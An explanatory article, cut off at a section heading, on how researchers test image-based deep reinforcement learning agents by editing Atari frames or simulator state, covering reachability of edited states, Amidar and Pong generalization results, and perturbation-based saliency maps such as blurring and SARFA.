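# Observation edits and simulator-state edits as tests of deep reinforcement learning agents

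## How an image-based agent sees a game, and where a test can intervene

An image-based game-playing agent is a program that receives pictures of a video game and returns joystick moves. Researchers train such agents by deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a neural network improves by trial and error. The trained network is a large set of numbers, and researchers can't tell what the agent responds to just by reading them. Two kinds of experiment help them find out. In an observation edit, the researcher changes the picture before it reaches the agent but doesn't change the game. In a state edit, the researcher changes the game itself, for instance by moving the ball, and the game then draws a new picture. Most of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, and Pong is the simplest of them.

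In Pong, the agent and the computer each move a paddle to hit a ball back and forth across the screen. The agent's paddle is on the right, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation. The agent receives a reward of one point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses a point when the ball gets past its own paddle. An episode is one game, from the first serve to the final score. The policy is the rule that takes what the agent currently receives and gives an action, or a probability for each action. People often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably, according to OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to the field. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward over an episode. Researchers mostly make their edits after training, when the weights no longer change.

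### From game state to action

The game state is the set of variables that the simulator stores. For a simple simulated Pong, *MotionJEPA* (2026) lists eight: the positions of the two paddles, the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, and the two scores. The Atari console keeps its variables in 128 bytes of memory, and *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) treats those bytes as a full description of the game. That is very nearly right, though the save command in the emulator that most researchers use also stores the processor's registers and address counters (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012).

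The renderer is the function F that turns a game state into a frame, a single image of 210 by 160 pixels. F loses information. As Hausknecht and Stone point out, a Pong frame shows the ball's position but not its velocity, so a ball moving left and a ball moving right can give exactly the same frame. Papers in this field often fail to distinguish the state from the frame. OpenAI warns that formulas tend to use the symbol for the state where the observation belongs, and many authors call the frame itself a "state". A reader who meets the phrase "altered state" therefore has to check whether the researcher changed the game state or only the image.

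A single frame does not show motion, so researchers give the agent several frames at once. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) and a method of preparing frames that most later work follows. The method converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it, crops it to 84 by 84 pixels and combines the last four into one input, called the frame stack. The changes in the ball's position across the four frames show its direction and speed. Hausknecht and Stone examined 49 Atari games and could not identify one in which the agent still lacked information about the game state with four frames.

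In the common setup, described in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the agent acts only on every fourth emulator frame, and the emulator repeats the chosen action in between. Each of the four images in the agent's stack is the pixel-by-pixel maximum of two neighboring frames, because the console does not draw every object in every frame. The stack therefore covers sixteen emulator frames, or about a quarter of a second of play. An edit to "the frame" can mean an edit to one of these four images or to all of them, and the two can have quite different effects.

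The network turns the stack into one number per action. In a DQN, each number estimates the future reward from taking that action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Other networks output a probability for each action, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. The simulator then uses the action and the current game state to compute the next game state. In many test setups, the emulator ignores the new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. The renderer draws the next frame, and the cycle starts again.

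### Setting one node by hand

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For an image-based agent the main line runs

game state → frame → frame stack → network output → action → next game state

with two additions. The earlier frames also have arrows into the frame stack, and the game state has an arrow of its own to the next game state, because the ball keeps flying whatever the agent does. There is no arrow from the game state to the network that bypasses the frames. Whatever the agent picks up about the ball, it picks up from pixels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, drew a graph of this kind in order to criticize a popular way of explaining agents.

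An intervention, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it, sets one node to a chosen value from outside. The node's usual causes no longer determine it, so the arrows into it stop applying, while the arrows out of it work as before. The intervention can therefore affect only what is downstream of the node.

Suppose the ball is at row 60 of the screen, near the top, and a researcher wants to know what the agent would do if the ball were at row 150, near the bottom.

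An observation edit sets the frame node. For example, the researcher erases the ball's pixels at row 60 and paints them at row 150, so the frame no longer equals F of the game state. The simulator still has the ball at row 60 and computes bounces, points and rewards from there. If the agent moves its paddle down to meet the painted ball, it may well miss the real one. In the next frame the ball is back near the top, unless the researcher repaints every frame. Most observation edits change only part of the image, so the other pixels still depend on the game state. Atrey and colleagues draw such an edit as an extra arrow from the researcher into the frame.

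A state edit changes the simulator's variables, and the renderer then draws the frame from them as usual. For example, a researcher can write 150 into the variable that holds the ball's vertical position. The ball then flies on from row 150, and the reward depends on whether the agent returns it. Such an edit requires access to the simulator's variables. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, overwrite the console's memory while the game runs. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *TOYBOX*, rewrote three Atari games from scratch so that a researcher can pause them, export the game state, change it and resume.

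After a state edit, the current frame is always one that the renderer can draw, because the renderer produces it from the edited state. An observation edit doesn't guarantee this, and the edited frame can be impossible in several ways.

State edits also have complications. If the researcher reverses only the ball's velocity, the current frame and the stack stay the same, so the network's output cannot differ until later frames arrive. If the researcher moves the ball, the three older images in the stack still show it on its former path, so it appears to jump. The simulator also continues to apply its rules after the edit. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so moving the ball and letting the game run will soon move the opponent too.

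### What it means to track a variable

We can write the game state as (*v*, *w*), where *v* is the variable of interest and *w* is everything else. An agent tracks *v* over some range of game states if, when *v* changes in the game and *w* stays the same, the agent changes its behavior in the way that the change in *v* warrants.

The definition requires a change in the game itself, so the claim concerns the ball rather than a patch of bright pixels. Everything else stays fixed, including the opponent's paddle, because otherwise the agent might be responding to that. The behavior also has to change in the right way. For example, if an approaching ball is going to arrive lower, the paddle should end up lower. The right response depends on the task and is not always obvious. While the ball is moving away from the agent, its exact height matters little, so an agent that stays still has not failed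 to track it. A careful researcher therefore writes down the expected response before running the test. The claim should also include the range of game states it covers, since an agent might follow the ball properly in the middle of the court and lose it near the walls.

Many reported findings about agents are weaker than this. A common one is that the output changes when certain pixels change. For example, covering the ball with a grey patch shifts the probabilities of "up" and "down". We would expect this shift from an agent that tracks the ball, but also from a network that reacts to grey patches, and the shift alone does not show whether the agent would move the right way for a ball somewhere else. The test can also miss an agent that tracks the ball. If the patch covers the ball in only one image, the agent may hardly react, because the other three images in the stack still show it.

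A correlation between the variable and the behavior is also not enough to show tracking. In recordings of play, the agent's paddle rises when the ball rises. We can establish this correlation from recordings alone, without intervening.

Saying that an agent pursues something as a goal is a stronger claim than saying that the agent tracks it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and free her captive joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more reward than climbing, so agents tend to stay there. An agent that punches monkeys well presumably tracks them, but its skill is not evidence that it is trying to rescue the joey. Moving the monkeys and finding that the agent responds appropriately each time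 would not provide that evidence either. Evidence of a goal would have to come from a different kind of test, such as one that blocks the usual route to an outcome and checks whether the agent finds another.

### Why watching ordinary play is not enough

Tosch and colleagues note that researchers who cannot intervene in a game have only observational data to reason from. Pong shows how little such data can reveal. According to Blüml and colleagues, the computer's paddle follows a fixed rule, moving down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above. The paddle's height therefore stays close to the ball's, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation above 99 percent between the two.

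One policy might move the agent's paddle toward the height of the ball, while another ignores the ball and moves the paddle toward the height of the opponent's paddle. Against the built-in opponent, the two would behave almost alike. Longer recordings would help little, because the moments that could distinguish the two policies, when the ball is high and the opponent is low, rarely occur.

Trained agents seem to rely on the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues took agents trained on ordinary Pong and made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents' performance fell to the level of random play. Before the test, heat maps of the pixels that affect the networks' output had highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looked like a sensible way to play, so the maps gave no reason to expect the failure.

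That result in effect comes from an observation edit, because the opponent keeps playing and only the picture changes. Ordinary Pong never shows a rally with only one paddle on the court, so the agents might have failed because the picture was unfamiliar, regardless of how they had used the opponent. Seeing the opponent's paddle is clearly not necessary to play, since Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents that choose actions from a list of object positions that leaves out the opponent, and these agents could play both versions of the game.

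A second experiment makes the strange picture a less likely explanation. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports on a custom-built Pong with two versions of the computer opponent. One always follows the ball, and the other follows it only while the ball is coming toward it. An agent trained against the first did no better than random moves against the second or against a human player. The renderer drew every frame in this test normally, with two paddles and a ball, but the left paddle moved differently in relation to the ball. The paper concludes only that the result "seems to suggest" that the agent used the opponent's paddle as an additional sign of where the ball was. That caution is reasonable because a new opponent also changes the run of play, so the experiment did not change just one variable.

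To show that an agent tracks the ball and not the opponent, a researcher has to put the ball in one place and the opponent in another, which almost never happens in ordinary play. The better a test separates the two variables, the less its frames resemble those from the agent's training. This is true of both state edits and observation edits, but only an observation edit can also produce a picture that the game could not have drawn.

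If a researcher paints the ball lower in a frame and the paddle goes down, the edited pixels certainly pushed the network toward "down" in that frame. The claim that the agent tracks the ball's height is stronger, because it requires the agent to respond the same way to frames the game itself would draw with the ball lower and all else equal. For both observation edits and simulator-state edits, the question is when the results justify this claim about a game variable, rather than only a claim about pixels.

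## Which frames an agent could ever encounter

A common objection to an edited frame is that the agent could never encounter it, which can mean at least four things. A frame is *renderable* if the renderer produces it from at least one game state. It is *reachable* if some sequence of actions from a permitted start leads to such a state. It is *on-policy* if the agent being tested, following its own policy, meets such a state with more than negligible probability. It is *history-consistent* if it could follow from the frames the agent has already received and the actions it has taken.

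| Frame | Renderable | Reachable | On-policy | History-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong ball smeared into a wide grey smudge | no | no | no | no |
| Amidar board that starts with one distant stretch of track already painted | yes | no | no | yes |
| Pong scoreboard on which a very strong agent trails 15 to 0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary Pong frame, but with the ball 90 rows from its place in the frame before | yes | yes | yes | no |

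The console draws the Pong ball as a small solid block, so no value of the ball's variables produces a smudge. Shrinking the frame to 84 by 84 pixels softens the ball's edges slightly, so a fair comparison uses an ordinary frame after shrinking. No values of Seaquest's variables seem to produce the generated frame that shows the player's submarine twice, either.

In Amidar, a maze game, the player paints each stretch of track by moving along it. The simulator can draw a painted stretch far from the player and continue the game from there, but the player could not have painted it without also painting the track in between. In another Amidar test, Atrey and colleagues used a score that does not match the painted track, which is unreachable for a similar reason. In Pong, an agent that holds still will soon be losing by the lopsided score, but an agent that wins nearly every point will almost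 never see it.

Every on-policy frame is reachable, and every reachable frame is renderable. History-consistency is a separate property because it depends on the preceding frames. When the ball jumps, the agent may have seen the resulting frame thousands of times, but that frame cannot follow the one before it. Once play begins on the pre-painted Amidar board, each frame follows properly from the last, even though no normal game leads to that board.

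Reachability is a property of game states, and a frame shows only part of the state. If a researcher changes a hidden timer, for example, the game may be in an unreachable state even though the frame looks ordinary.

### How few images the console can draw

A rough count suggests that a game can render almost none of the possible 84 by 84 grey images. Each image has 7,056 pixels, and each pixel takes one of 256 grey levels (8 bits), so there are 2^56,448 possible images. The console's 128 bytes of memory hold 1,024 bits, which have at most 2^1,024 settings. The game's program, usually 2 to 4 kilobytes long according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), is stored in the cartridge and stays the same during play, so it doesn't add to this count. If the memory determines the picture, a game has at most 2^1,024 different frames. The chance that a randomly chosen grey image is renderable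 is then at most 1 in 2^55,424, or about 1 in 10^16,684.

This gap exists even before the frames are shrunk and greyscaled. A full-size frame has 33,600 pixels, and *The Arcade Learning Environment* describes a palette of 128 colors, so a frame has 235,200 bits at 7 bits per pixel.

The figure of 1,024 bits is approximate, because the processor's registers and other parts of the console also hold information. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the console in software and matched an existing emulator's memory and screen exactly on 64 games. Besides the memory and the processor, the hardware has an interval timer and a graphics chip with registers for colors, sprite shapes and sprite positions. The graphics chip cannot store a whole picture, so the processor has to rewrite the chip's registers while the television's electron beam crosses the screen. The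 picture therefore also depends on what those registers hold at each moment. Some cartridges carry extra memory.

Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, argues that the 128 bytes of RAM determine how most games continue, since a program has nowhere else to keep data from one frame to the next. In six games that use a rotating paddle controller, including Pong and Breakout, the game state also includes the paddle's position. The emulator's save files contain more than the game state. They include the frame number, so the same position reached at frame 5 and at frame 6 would count as two states.

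These corrections hardly affect the estimate. Even if registers, timers and extra memory tripled the total to 3,072 bits, the share of renderable images would still be below 1 in 2^53,000.

Researchers, however, choose their edits deliberately. If they erase the Pong ball and repaint it elsewhere in the right shape and color, the result can be exactly the frame that the game would have drawn. The estimate matters more for methods that can set pixels to any value, because nothing restricts their output to the tiny set of frames the game can render. The estimate also doesn't measure how an agent will react. One pixel that is slightly too bright can make a frame unrenderable but probably doesn't affect the agent's play.

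Reachable states are harder to count. For each of 103 games, Nelson worked outward from the starting state, listing reachable states until the list passed a million. In Pong, each state led on average to only 1.06 new states per emulator frame, although the player has six possible actions. Even at that rate, the list passes a million after about three seconds of play. Nobody can list all the reachable states of such a game, so researchers usually have to argue from the rules that a state is unreachable, as with the isolated stretch of painted track.

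### States that no policy leads to

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give formal definitions. They take a trained agent with policy π, a set of permitted starting states, and a small positive threshold α, and they divide the set S of all game states as follows:

- On-policy states are those that the agent encounters with probability greater than α when it follows π.
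- Off-policy states are those that some policy encounters with probability greater than α, but that are not on-policy for this agent.
- Unreachable states are all the other states in S. No policy encounters them with probability greater than α.

The threshold α matters only when chance is involved. In a deterministic game with a single start, a fixed policy either always passes through a given state or never does. In a game with random events, α also excludes states that can occur but are unlikely under every policy. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) use a looser rule in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, calling a state reachable if some policy has a nonzero chance of encountering it in training.

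Reachability also depends on which starting states a researcher allows. In one of Weltevrede and colleagues' experiments, an agent trains on 200 layouts of a four-room maze. A test layout counts as reachable only if its doorways and goal are in the same places as in one of the training layouts. Adding an unreachable layout to the training set would make its states reachable without changing how they look.

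The set S contains only states for which the game's transition function, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, gives a result. A smeared Pong ball does not count even as an unreachable state, because the game has no rule for what happens to a smear next. Witty and colleagues would not expect an agent to do well on random configurations of pixels, and they do not count its failure there as a failure to generalize. The relevant transition function depends on the claim. It has to cover the positions of the player and the enemies for a claim about Amidar, and also things like the paddle in Breakout for a claim about all Atari games.

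For each group of states, Witty and colleagues ask whether the agent's estimates are accurate and whether its play is good. In on-policy states, they require

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β

where v̂(s) is the agent's own estimate of the future reward from state s, v_π(s) is the reward that it goes on to collect on average, v\*(s) is the most that any policy could collect, and δ and β are small tolerances. They call success here "repetition". Success in off-policy states is "interpolation" and success in unreachable states is "extrapolation", and for these the two conditions have to hold for every action the agent might take first.

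One reason to test agents on unreachable states comes from a thought experiment about an agent that stores its estimates in a table, with one entry for each state and action. With enough exploration, the agent could visit every reachable state and fill in the table correctly. It would then pass the tests of repetition and interpolation, but most people would not say that it generalizes, since it only looks up what it stored. Unreachable states also have a practical advantage. An outside evaluator often has no record of the agent's training and cannot tell whether the agent has already visited a given off-policy state, but can be sure that it has never visited an unreachable one.

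Tosch and colleagues accept that an agent need not handle states that never occur if it will only ever run in the game it trained on, where fitting that game closely is reasonable. But such states can be needed to test a claim about what the agent has learned, because two quite different policies can behave alike in all the states that normally occur, as with the Pong agents and the opponent's paddle.

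### Five edits to Amidar

Witty and colleagues applied their definitions to Amidar. The player moves over a grid of 88 line segments, earns reward the first time it covers each one, and loses if it touches any of five enemies. The researchers wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, which lets a user move the player and the enemies, and fill in or add segments. By default, the enemies follow a timetable that mimics the original game. The main agent was a DQN with several later improvements. It received the usual four grey frames and trained for about 50 million actions, starting every game from the same position.

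The researchers made five kinds of state edit, all before the first move. They also trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of altered game to find out how much reward an agent used to that game can get.

| Edit before play | Benchmark agent's reward, as a share of baseline |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment at a random place | 94% |
| Shift one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
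| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four non-adjacent segments | 77% |
| Start the player on a random free tile, away from the enemies | 90% |

*Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper by Witty, Lee and colleagues, points out that the replica is nearly faithful and the game is deterministic, so an edit before play puts the agent in a state it never encountered in training. Editing before play also avoids the problem of the jumping ball, because there are no earlier frames for the new one to be inconsistent with. Whether a frame is renderable depends on the renderer, and the relevant one here is Intervenidar's, because the agent trained on its frames. Whether the original cartridge could draw an added segment is a separate question.

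In the paper's opening example, the researchers filled in one segment and left the rest of the board unchanged. This edit put the player slightly closer to finishing the level, yet the agent's reward fell roughly tenfold. Across all the experiments, filled segments and random starts hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered a single segment.

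A low score could also mean that the altered board is hard, so the benchmark agents serve as a check. An agent trained with segments already filled in earned 77 percent of the baseline reward, and one trained from random starts earned 90 percent. The same kind of network can learn to play these boards, so the main agent's failure comes from what it learned in training, not from the boards' difficulty. When enemies were removed, however, the benchmark agent earned only 14 percent, which is odd because fewer enemies should make the game easier. Something may have gone wrong in its training. Whatever the reason, a low score for the main agent in that condition is weak evidence of a failure to generalize.

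When the main agent began from the normal start, the errors in its estimates of future reward were small and roughly balanced around zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, it always overestimated future reward, and the overestimates were generally largest in the conditions where it collected the least reward.

The off-policy states came from three sources and required no editing. For human starts, four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over from positions in 75 of the longer recordings. For agent swaps, a different trained agent played first. For random actions, the agent played normally, then made 10 or 20 random moves before resuming its own policy. The researchers repeated each test at nine points in the game, from 100 to 900 steps after the start. The agent overestimated its prospects from these states too, but the state edits produced larger overestimates and shorter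 episodes.

By the time a human player hands over control in an off-policy test, the player's position, the enemies and the filled segments all differ from what the agent is used to, so a researcher cannot tell which difference caused a failure. A controlled edit avoids this problem by changing only one of them.

Witty and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar the edited states were to the network by comparing the activity they produced in its last layer with the activity produced by training states. The agent tended to play worse in test states that were further from the training states by this measure. Boards with filled segments or random starts were among the most distant.

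An agent that got more varied training, by beginning every training episode with 50 random actions, collected almost twice as much reward from human starts and on all the edited boards, although it had never trained on an edited board. Weltevrede and colleagues offer an explanation, using a small maze in which each training layout has its own background color. Along the best routes, the color always matches the correct move, and an agent that trains only on those routes fails on an unreachable layout with a new background color. When the agent trains on all reachable states, each color appears with several correct moves, so color no longer predicts the move, and the agent does better on the unreachable layout.

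A state edit therefore guarantees that the renderer can draw the frame, but not that play could lead to it or that it resembles anything in the agent's training. The Amidar agent may well respond properly to filled segments on the boards it usually meets, so its collapse on an edited board shows only that any such tracking does not extend to that board.

Agents do not always fail in unfamiliar states. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at angles that the original game may not allow. For nearly every angle, an agent trained for 50 million steps cleared the level in at least one of 30 attempts. The agent scored nothing when the launch was exactly horizontal, because the ball bounced between the side walls forever.

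### Possible states that the agent never visits

Even without edits, much of a game can be unfamiliar to a trained agent, because the agent tends to follow the same few routes. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how this can hide what the agent responds to. In the paper's maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but it soon settles into one path after green and another after purple, so its location alone is enough to choose the goal.

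Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal. All the positions and routes in this test were possible in the original maze, but the agents never took those routes. Suau and colleagues call the effect policy confounding, because the agent's own policy creates the misleading correlation between location and signal. In normal play, the agent appears to track the signal. Its reliance on location shows only in states that it could reach but that its policy never visits. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five other studies that report evidence of the same effect.

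*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) describes a larger version of the agent swap. The study trained 160 agents to move four kinds of simulated robot, then had each agent take over in the middle of another agent's successful run. In the humanoid task, agents trained with PPO, a common method, failed 3.9 percent of the time in their own runs and 81.6 percent of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. For agents trained with another method, SAC, the failure rate rose from 0.92 to 38 percent. The original agents could nearly always continue from the same positions, so it was possible to succeed from them.

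The humanoid agents had each settled on a particular posture for keeping their balance, and they often fell when they had to take over from another agent's posture. When Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six humanoid agents visited, the groups hardly overlapped, even for agents trained with the same method. These agents receive numbers such as joint angles and speeds rather than images, so impossible images cannot explain their failures. The size of the effect depends on the task. Failure rates after a takeover were 10 percent or less for a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over.

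### Frames that do not fit what came before

By the same rough count as before, four grey images have 225,792 bits. A researcher could stack any four renderable frames in up to 2^4,096 combinations. The game itself can produce far fewer, because the state at the start of a stack and the joystick inputs over the next sixteen emulator frames determine everything in it. With at most 18 possible inputs per frame, that gives fewer than 2^1,091 stacks. Four ordinary frames can therefore form a stack that the game never produces. The jumping ball is one example, and another is a single frame repeated four times when the ball should be in flight.

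*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) measures how far an altered situation is from the current one by counting the actions needed to get from one to the other. It separately measures how likely the agent is to choose those actions. Suppose an agent needs either a red or a blue key to open a door and always prefers the blue one. The situation in which it holds the red key may be only a few actions away, but this agent is unlikely to get there.

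Gajcin and Dusparic applied both measures to the output of GANterfactual-RL, a method in which a neural network alters a situation so that the agent should choose a different action. In a small grid game about shooting a dragon, 76 percent of the altered situations obeyed the game's rules, and they were on average very similar to the originals, but a search of up to 20 actions ahead found almost none of them. In a second game, all the altered situations obeyed the rules, and the search again found practically none. The situations may still be reachable, since the search did not cover every possible sequence of actions, but the results show that a situation can look like the original and still be hard to reach from it through play.

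In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) built something close to an automatic check for history-consistency. They used it to detect adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes designed to make the agent choose a bad action. For each of five Atari games, they trained a second network on a million frames to predict the next frame from the previous frames and actions. The system flags a frame if the agent's action probabilities for it differ greatly from those for the predicted frame. It compared well with detectors that examine one image at a time, and it could detect attacks lasting 200 consecutive frames.

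A similar check should also catch many state edits made in the middle of play, even though the renderer drew every frame. However, the check compares the agent's actions, not the images, so it misses the edit if the ball jumps to a place where the agent would make the same move anyway.

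## Blurring and masking patches of the frame

A common observation edit covers or blurs one small patch of a frame. Researchers repeat the edit across the whole frame and record how much the agent's output changes each time. The result is a saliency map, a heat map of how much each part of the frame affects the output. The method uses only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works even when the researcher can't inspect the network or the game's variables.

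### From a grey square to a local blur

The method began with image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a photograph. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at every position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square covered the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

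A grey square removes what was under it but also adds a grey object with sharp edges. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, point out that such a square might increase a classifier's confidence that an image shows an elephant. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early alternative, which fills the square with random pixel values. Greydanus and colleagues chose a local blur, hoping to remove information while adding as little as possible.

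Their agents receive one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time instead of a stack of four, and a memory inside the network carries information over from earlier frames. The edit to the current frame I has four steps:

1. Blur the whole frame with a Gaussian blur of width 3 pixels. Call the result A.
2. Make a mask M, a grid of weights centered on the pixel (i, j). The weights are close to 1 at the center, about 0.6 five pixels away and about 0.14 ten pixels away.
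3. Blend the two images pixel by pixel: I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M. The new frame is blurred around (i, j) and unchanged further off.
4. Run the network on I and on I′, with the same earlier frames in both cases, and compare the outputs.

The comparison uses the network's raw outputs, one number per action, before the network converts them into probabilities. If u is the list of outputs for the original frame and u′ the list for the blurred one, the score for that location is

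S = ½ ‖u − u′‖²

which is half the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the outputs for three actions are (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the blur turns them into (1.4, 1.3, 0.5). The changes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the score is ½ × (0.36 + 0.09 + 0) = 0.225. In terms of probabilities, the first action falls from 63 to 43 percent. The score ignores the direction of the change. Outputs of (2.6, 0.7, 0.5) would also give 0.225, although the agent would then be more likely to take the first action.

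Greydanus and colleagues computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 locations per frame, and enlarged the resulting grid to the frame's size. They made a second map from the network's value estimate, its prediction of future reward, again taking half the squared change. For a trained Breakout agent, the policy map highlighted the ball and the paddle, while the value map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels through the wall of bricks.

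An agent may be tracking an object even if the object gets a low score. When the ball was approaching a strong Pong agent, the policy map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball moves predictably, so the agent needs little information about it from each new frame.

Scores from different moments of play are also hard to compare. In a separate test, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the numbers in the agent's memory by 1 percent and found the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. They acknowledge that the agent may be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. A blur could have a larger effect then for the same reason.

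### A cue planted in the frame

Researchers usually have no independent knowledge of what an agent relies on, so they have nothing to check a saliency map against. Greydanus and colleagues addressed this by adding a known cue to the frame. At each step, they encoded the most probable action of a strong "expert" agent in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the frame. They then trained new agents to copy the expert from these frames, which the agents could do by using the hint pixels and ignoring the game. They trained control agents in the same way but gave the hint pixels random values, so these agents had to use the rest of the frame.

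The researchers stopped training after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. They could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. The saliency maps separated them clearly in all three games because the maps for the agents with useful hints highlighted the hint pixels.

This observation edit gave the correct answer, even though no game would produce the blurred frames. The control agents make the result convincing. Both kinds of agent received the same blur over the same part of the frame, so a general reaction to blurring should have appeared in both sets of maps. The claim was also about pixels, and the hint corresponds to no variable of the game, so the researchers did not have to infer anything about the game from an edit to the picture.

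The cue was easy to find, however, because it sat in a fixed place away from the action. Maier and colleagues note that the study's researchers verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the feature themselves. Subtler shortcuts can escape notice. As *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) also points out, heat maps did not reveal the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle.

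Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps help people. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of two agents playing Breakout, one that relied on hints and a control. The students then watched the same videos with the maps added. After each viewing, they judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Hint-reading agent | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
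| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency maps | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

Before seeing the maps, 67.7 percent of the students said that the first agent mainly used the ball. Afterward, the same share said that it mainly used the hint pixels. The maps probably helped, but the number who chose the control agent rose only from 11 to 18. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so some of the improvement may come from a second viewing.

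### Effects on the chosen action

The half-squared-change score adds up the changes in all the outputs, including those for actions the agent did not take. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) use a chess position to show why this can mislead. The chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the plan, but removing it changes the value of every move, so earlier methods mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn whose removal raises the value of a different bishop move without changing the value of the chosen one.

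Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), works with the agent's estimate Q of the future reward from each action. It first converts the estimates into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(b), with the sum over all actions b

The quantity Δp is the drop in the chosen action's share after the edit. This is the "specificity" part, and it is zero if the edit raises or lowers all the estimates equally. For the "relevance" part, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining actions before and after the edit, and measures how far the two sets of shares differ by their Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical. It then combines the two parts:

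K = 1 / (1 + D) and S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either of them is low.

If the outputs in the earlier example are Q estimates, the chosen action's probability falls from 0.629 to 0.433, so Δp is 0.196. The probabilities of the other two actions, renormalized to sum to 1, change only from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.69 and 0.31, so D is about 0.01 and K is about 0.99. The SARFA score is about 0.33. If an edit instead lowers all three outputs by 1, the half-squared-change score is 1.5, nearly seven times the earlier 0.225, but the SARFA score is zero because the action probabilities don't change.

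Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who tried to solve fifteen puzzles. The players solved 56.7 percent without a map and 72.4 percent with SARFA maps. They did worse with the other two kinds of map than with none, solving 40.8 percent with maps that used the score of Greydanus and colleagues and 24.6 percent with maps from a 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues, which uses the plain change in the chosen action's Q estimate. The test measures how well a map points people to the pieces that matter for the solution, so it is weaker evidence about what the program itself relies on.

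The chess results also don't carry over directly to Atari. Removing a chess piece produces another chess position, which the program evaluates as usual, so the edit works much like a state edit. Puri and colleagues never remove a king, because the resulting position would be illegal. For Atari games, they use the same blur as Greydanus and colleagues and offer example maps instead of measurements. They acknowledge that their edits can produce invalid states, such as a game of Pong without a paddle, and that removing things can't reveal the importance of something absent, such as an empty square on a chessboard.

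Huber, Limmer and André (2021) independently supported this criticism in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They compared five methods on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Three were masking with solid squares, the blur method and SARFA. The other two, RISE and LIME, came from image classification. RISE covers the frame with many random masks and averages the results. LIME divides the frame into segments, blacks out different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the agent's responses.

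For their first metric, a "sanity check", they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new map each time. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. Across 1,000 frames from each game, most of the methods passed. LIME did badly on one of three similarity measures, probably because its segments keep the same outlines whatever the weights are.

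A more serious problem with the blur method was that its maps depended little on the weights of the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. When they kept the blur but scored only the output for the chosen action, the maps depended much more strongly on the output layer. The weakness therefore came from adding up the changes over all actions.

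### How the fill changes the map

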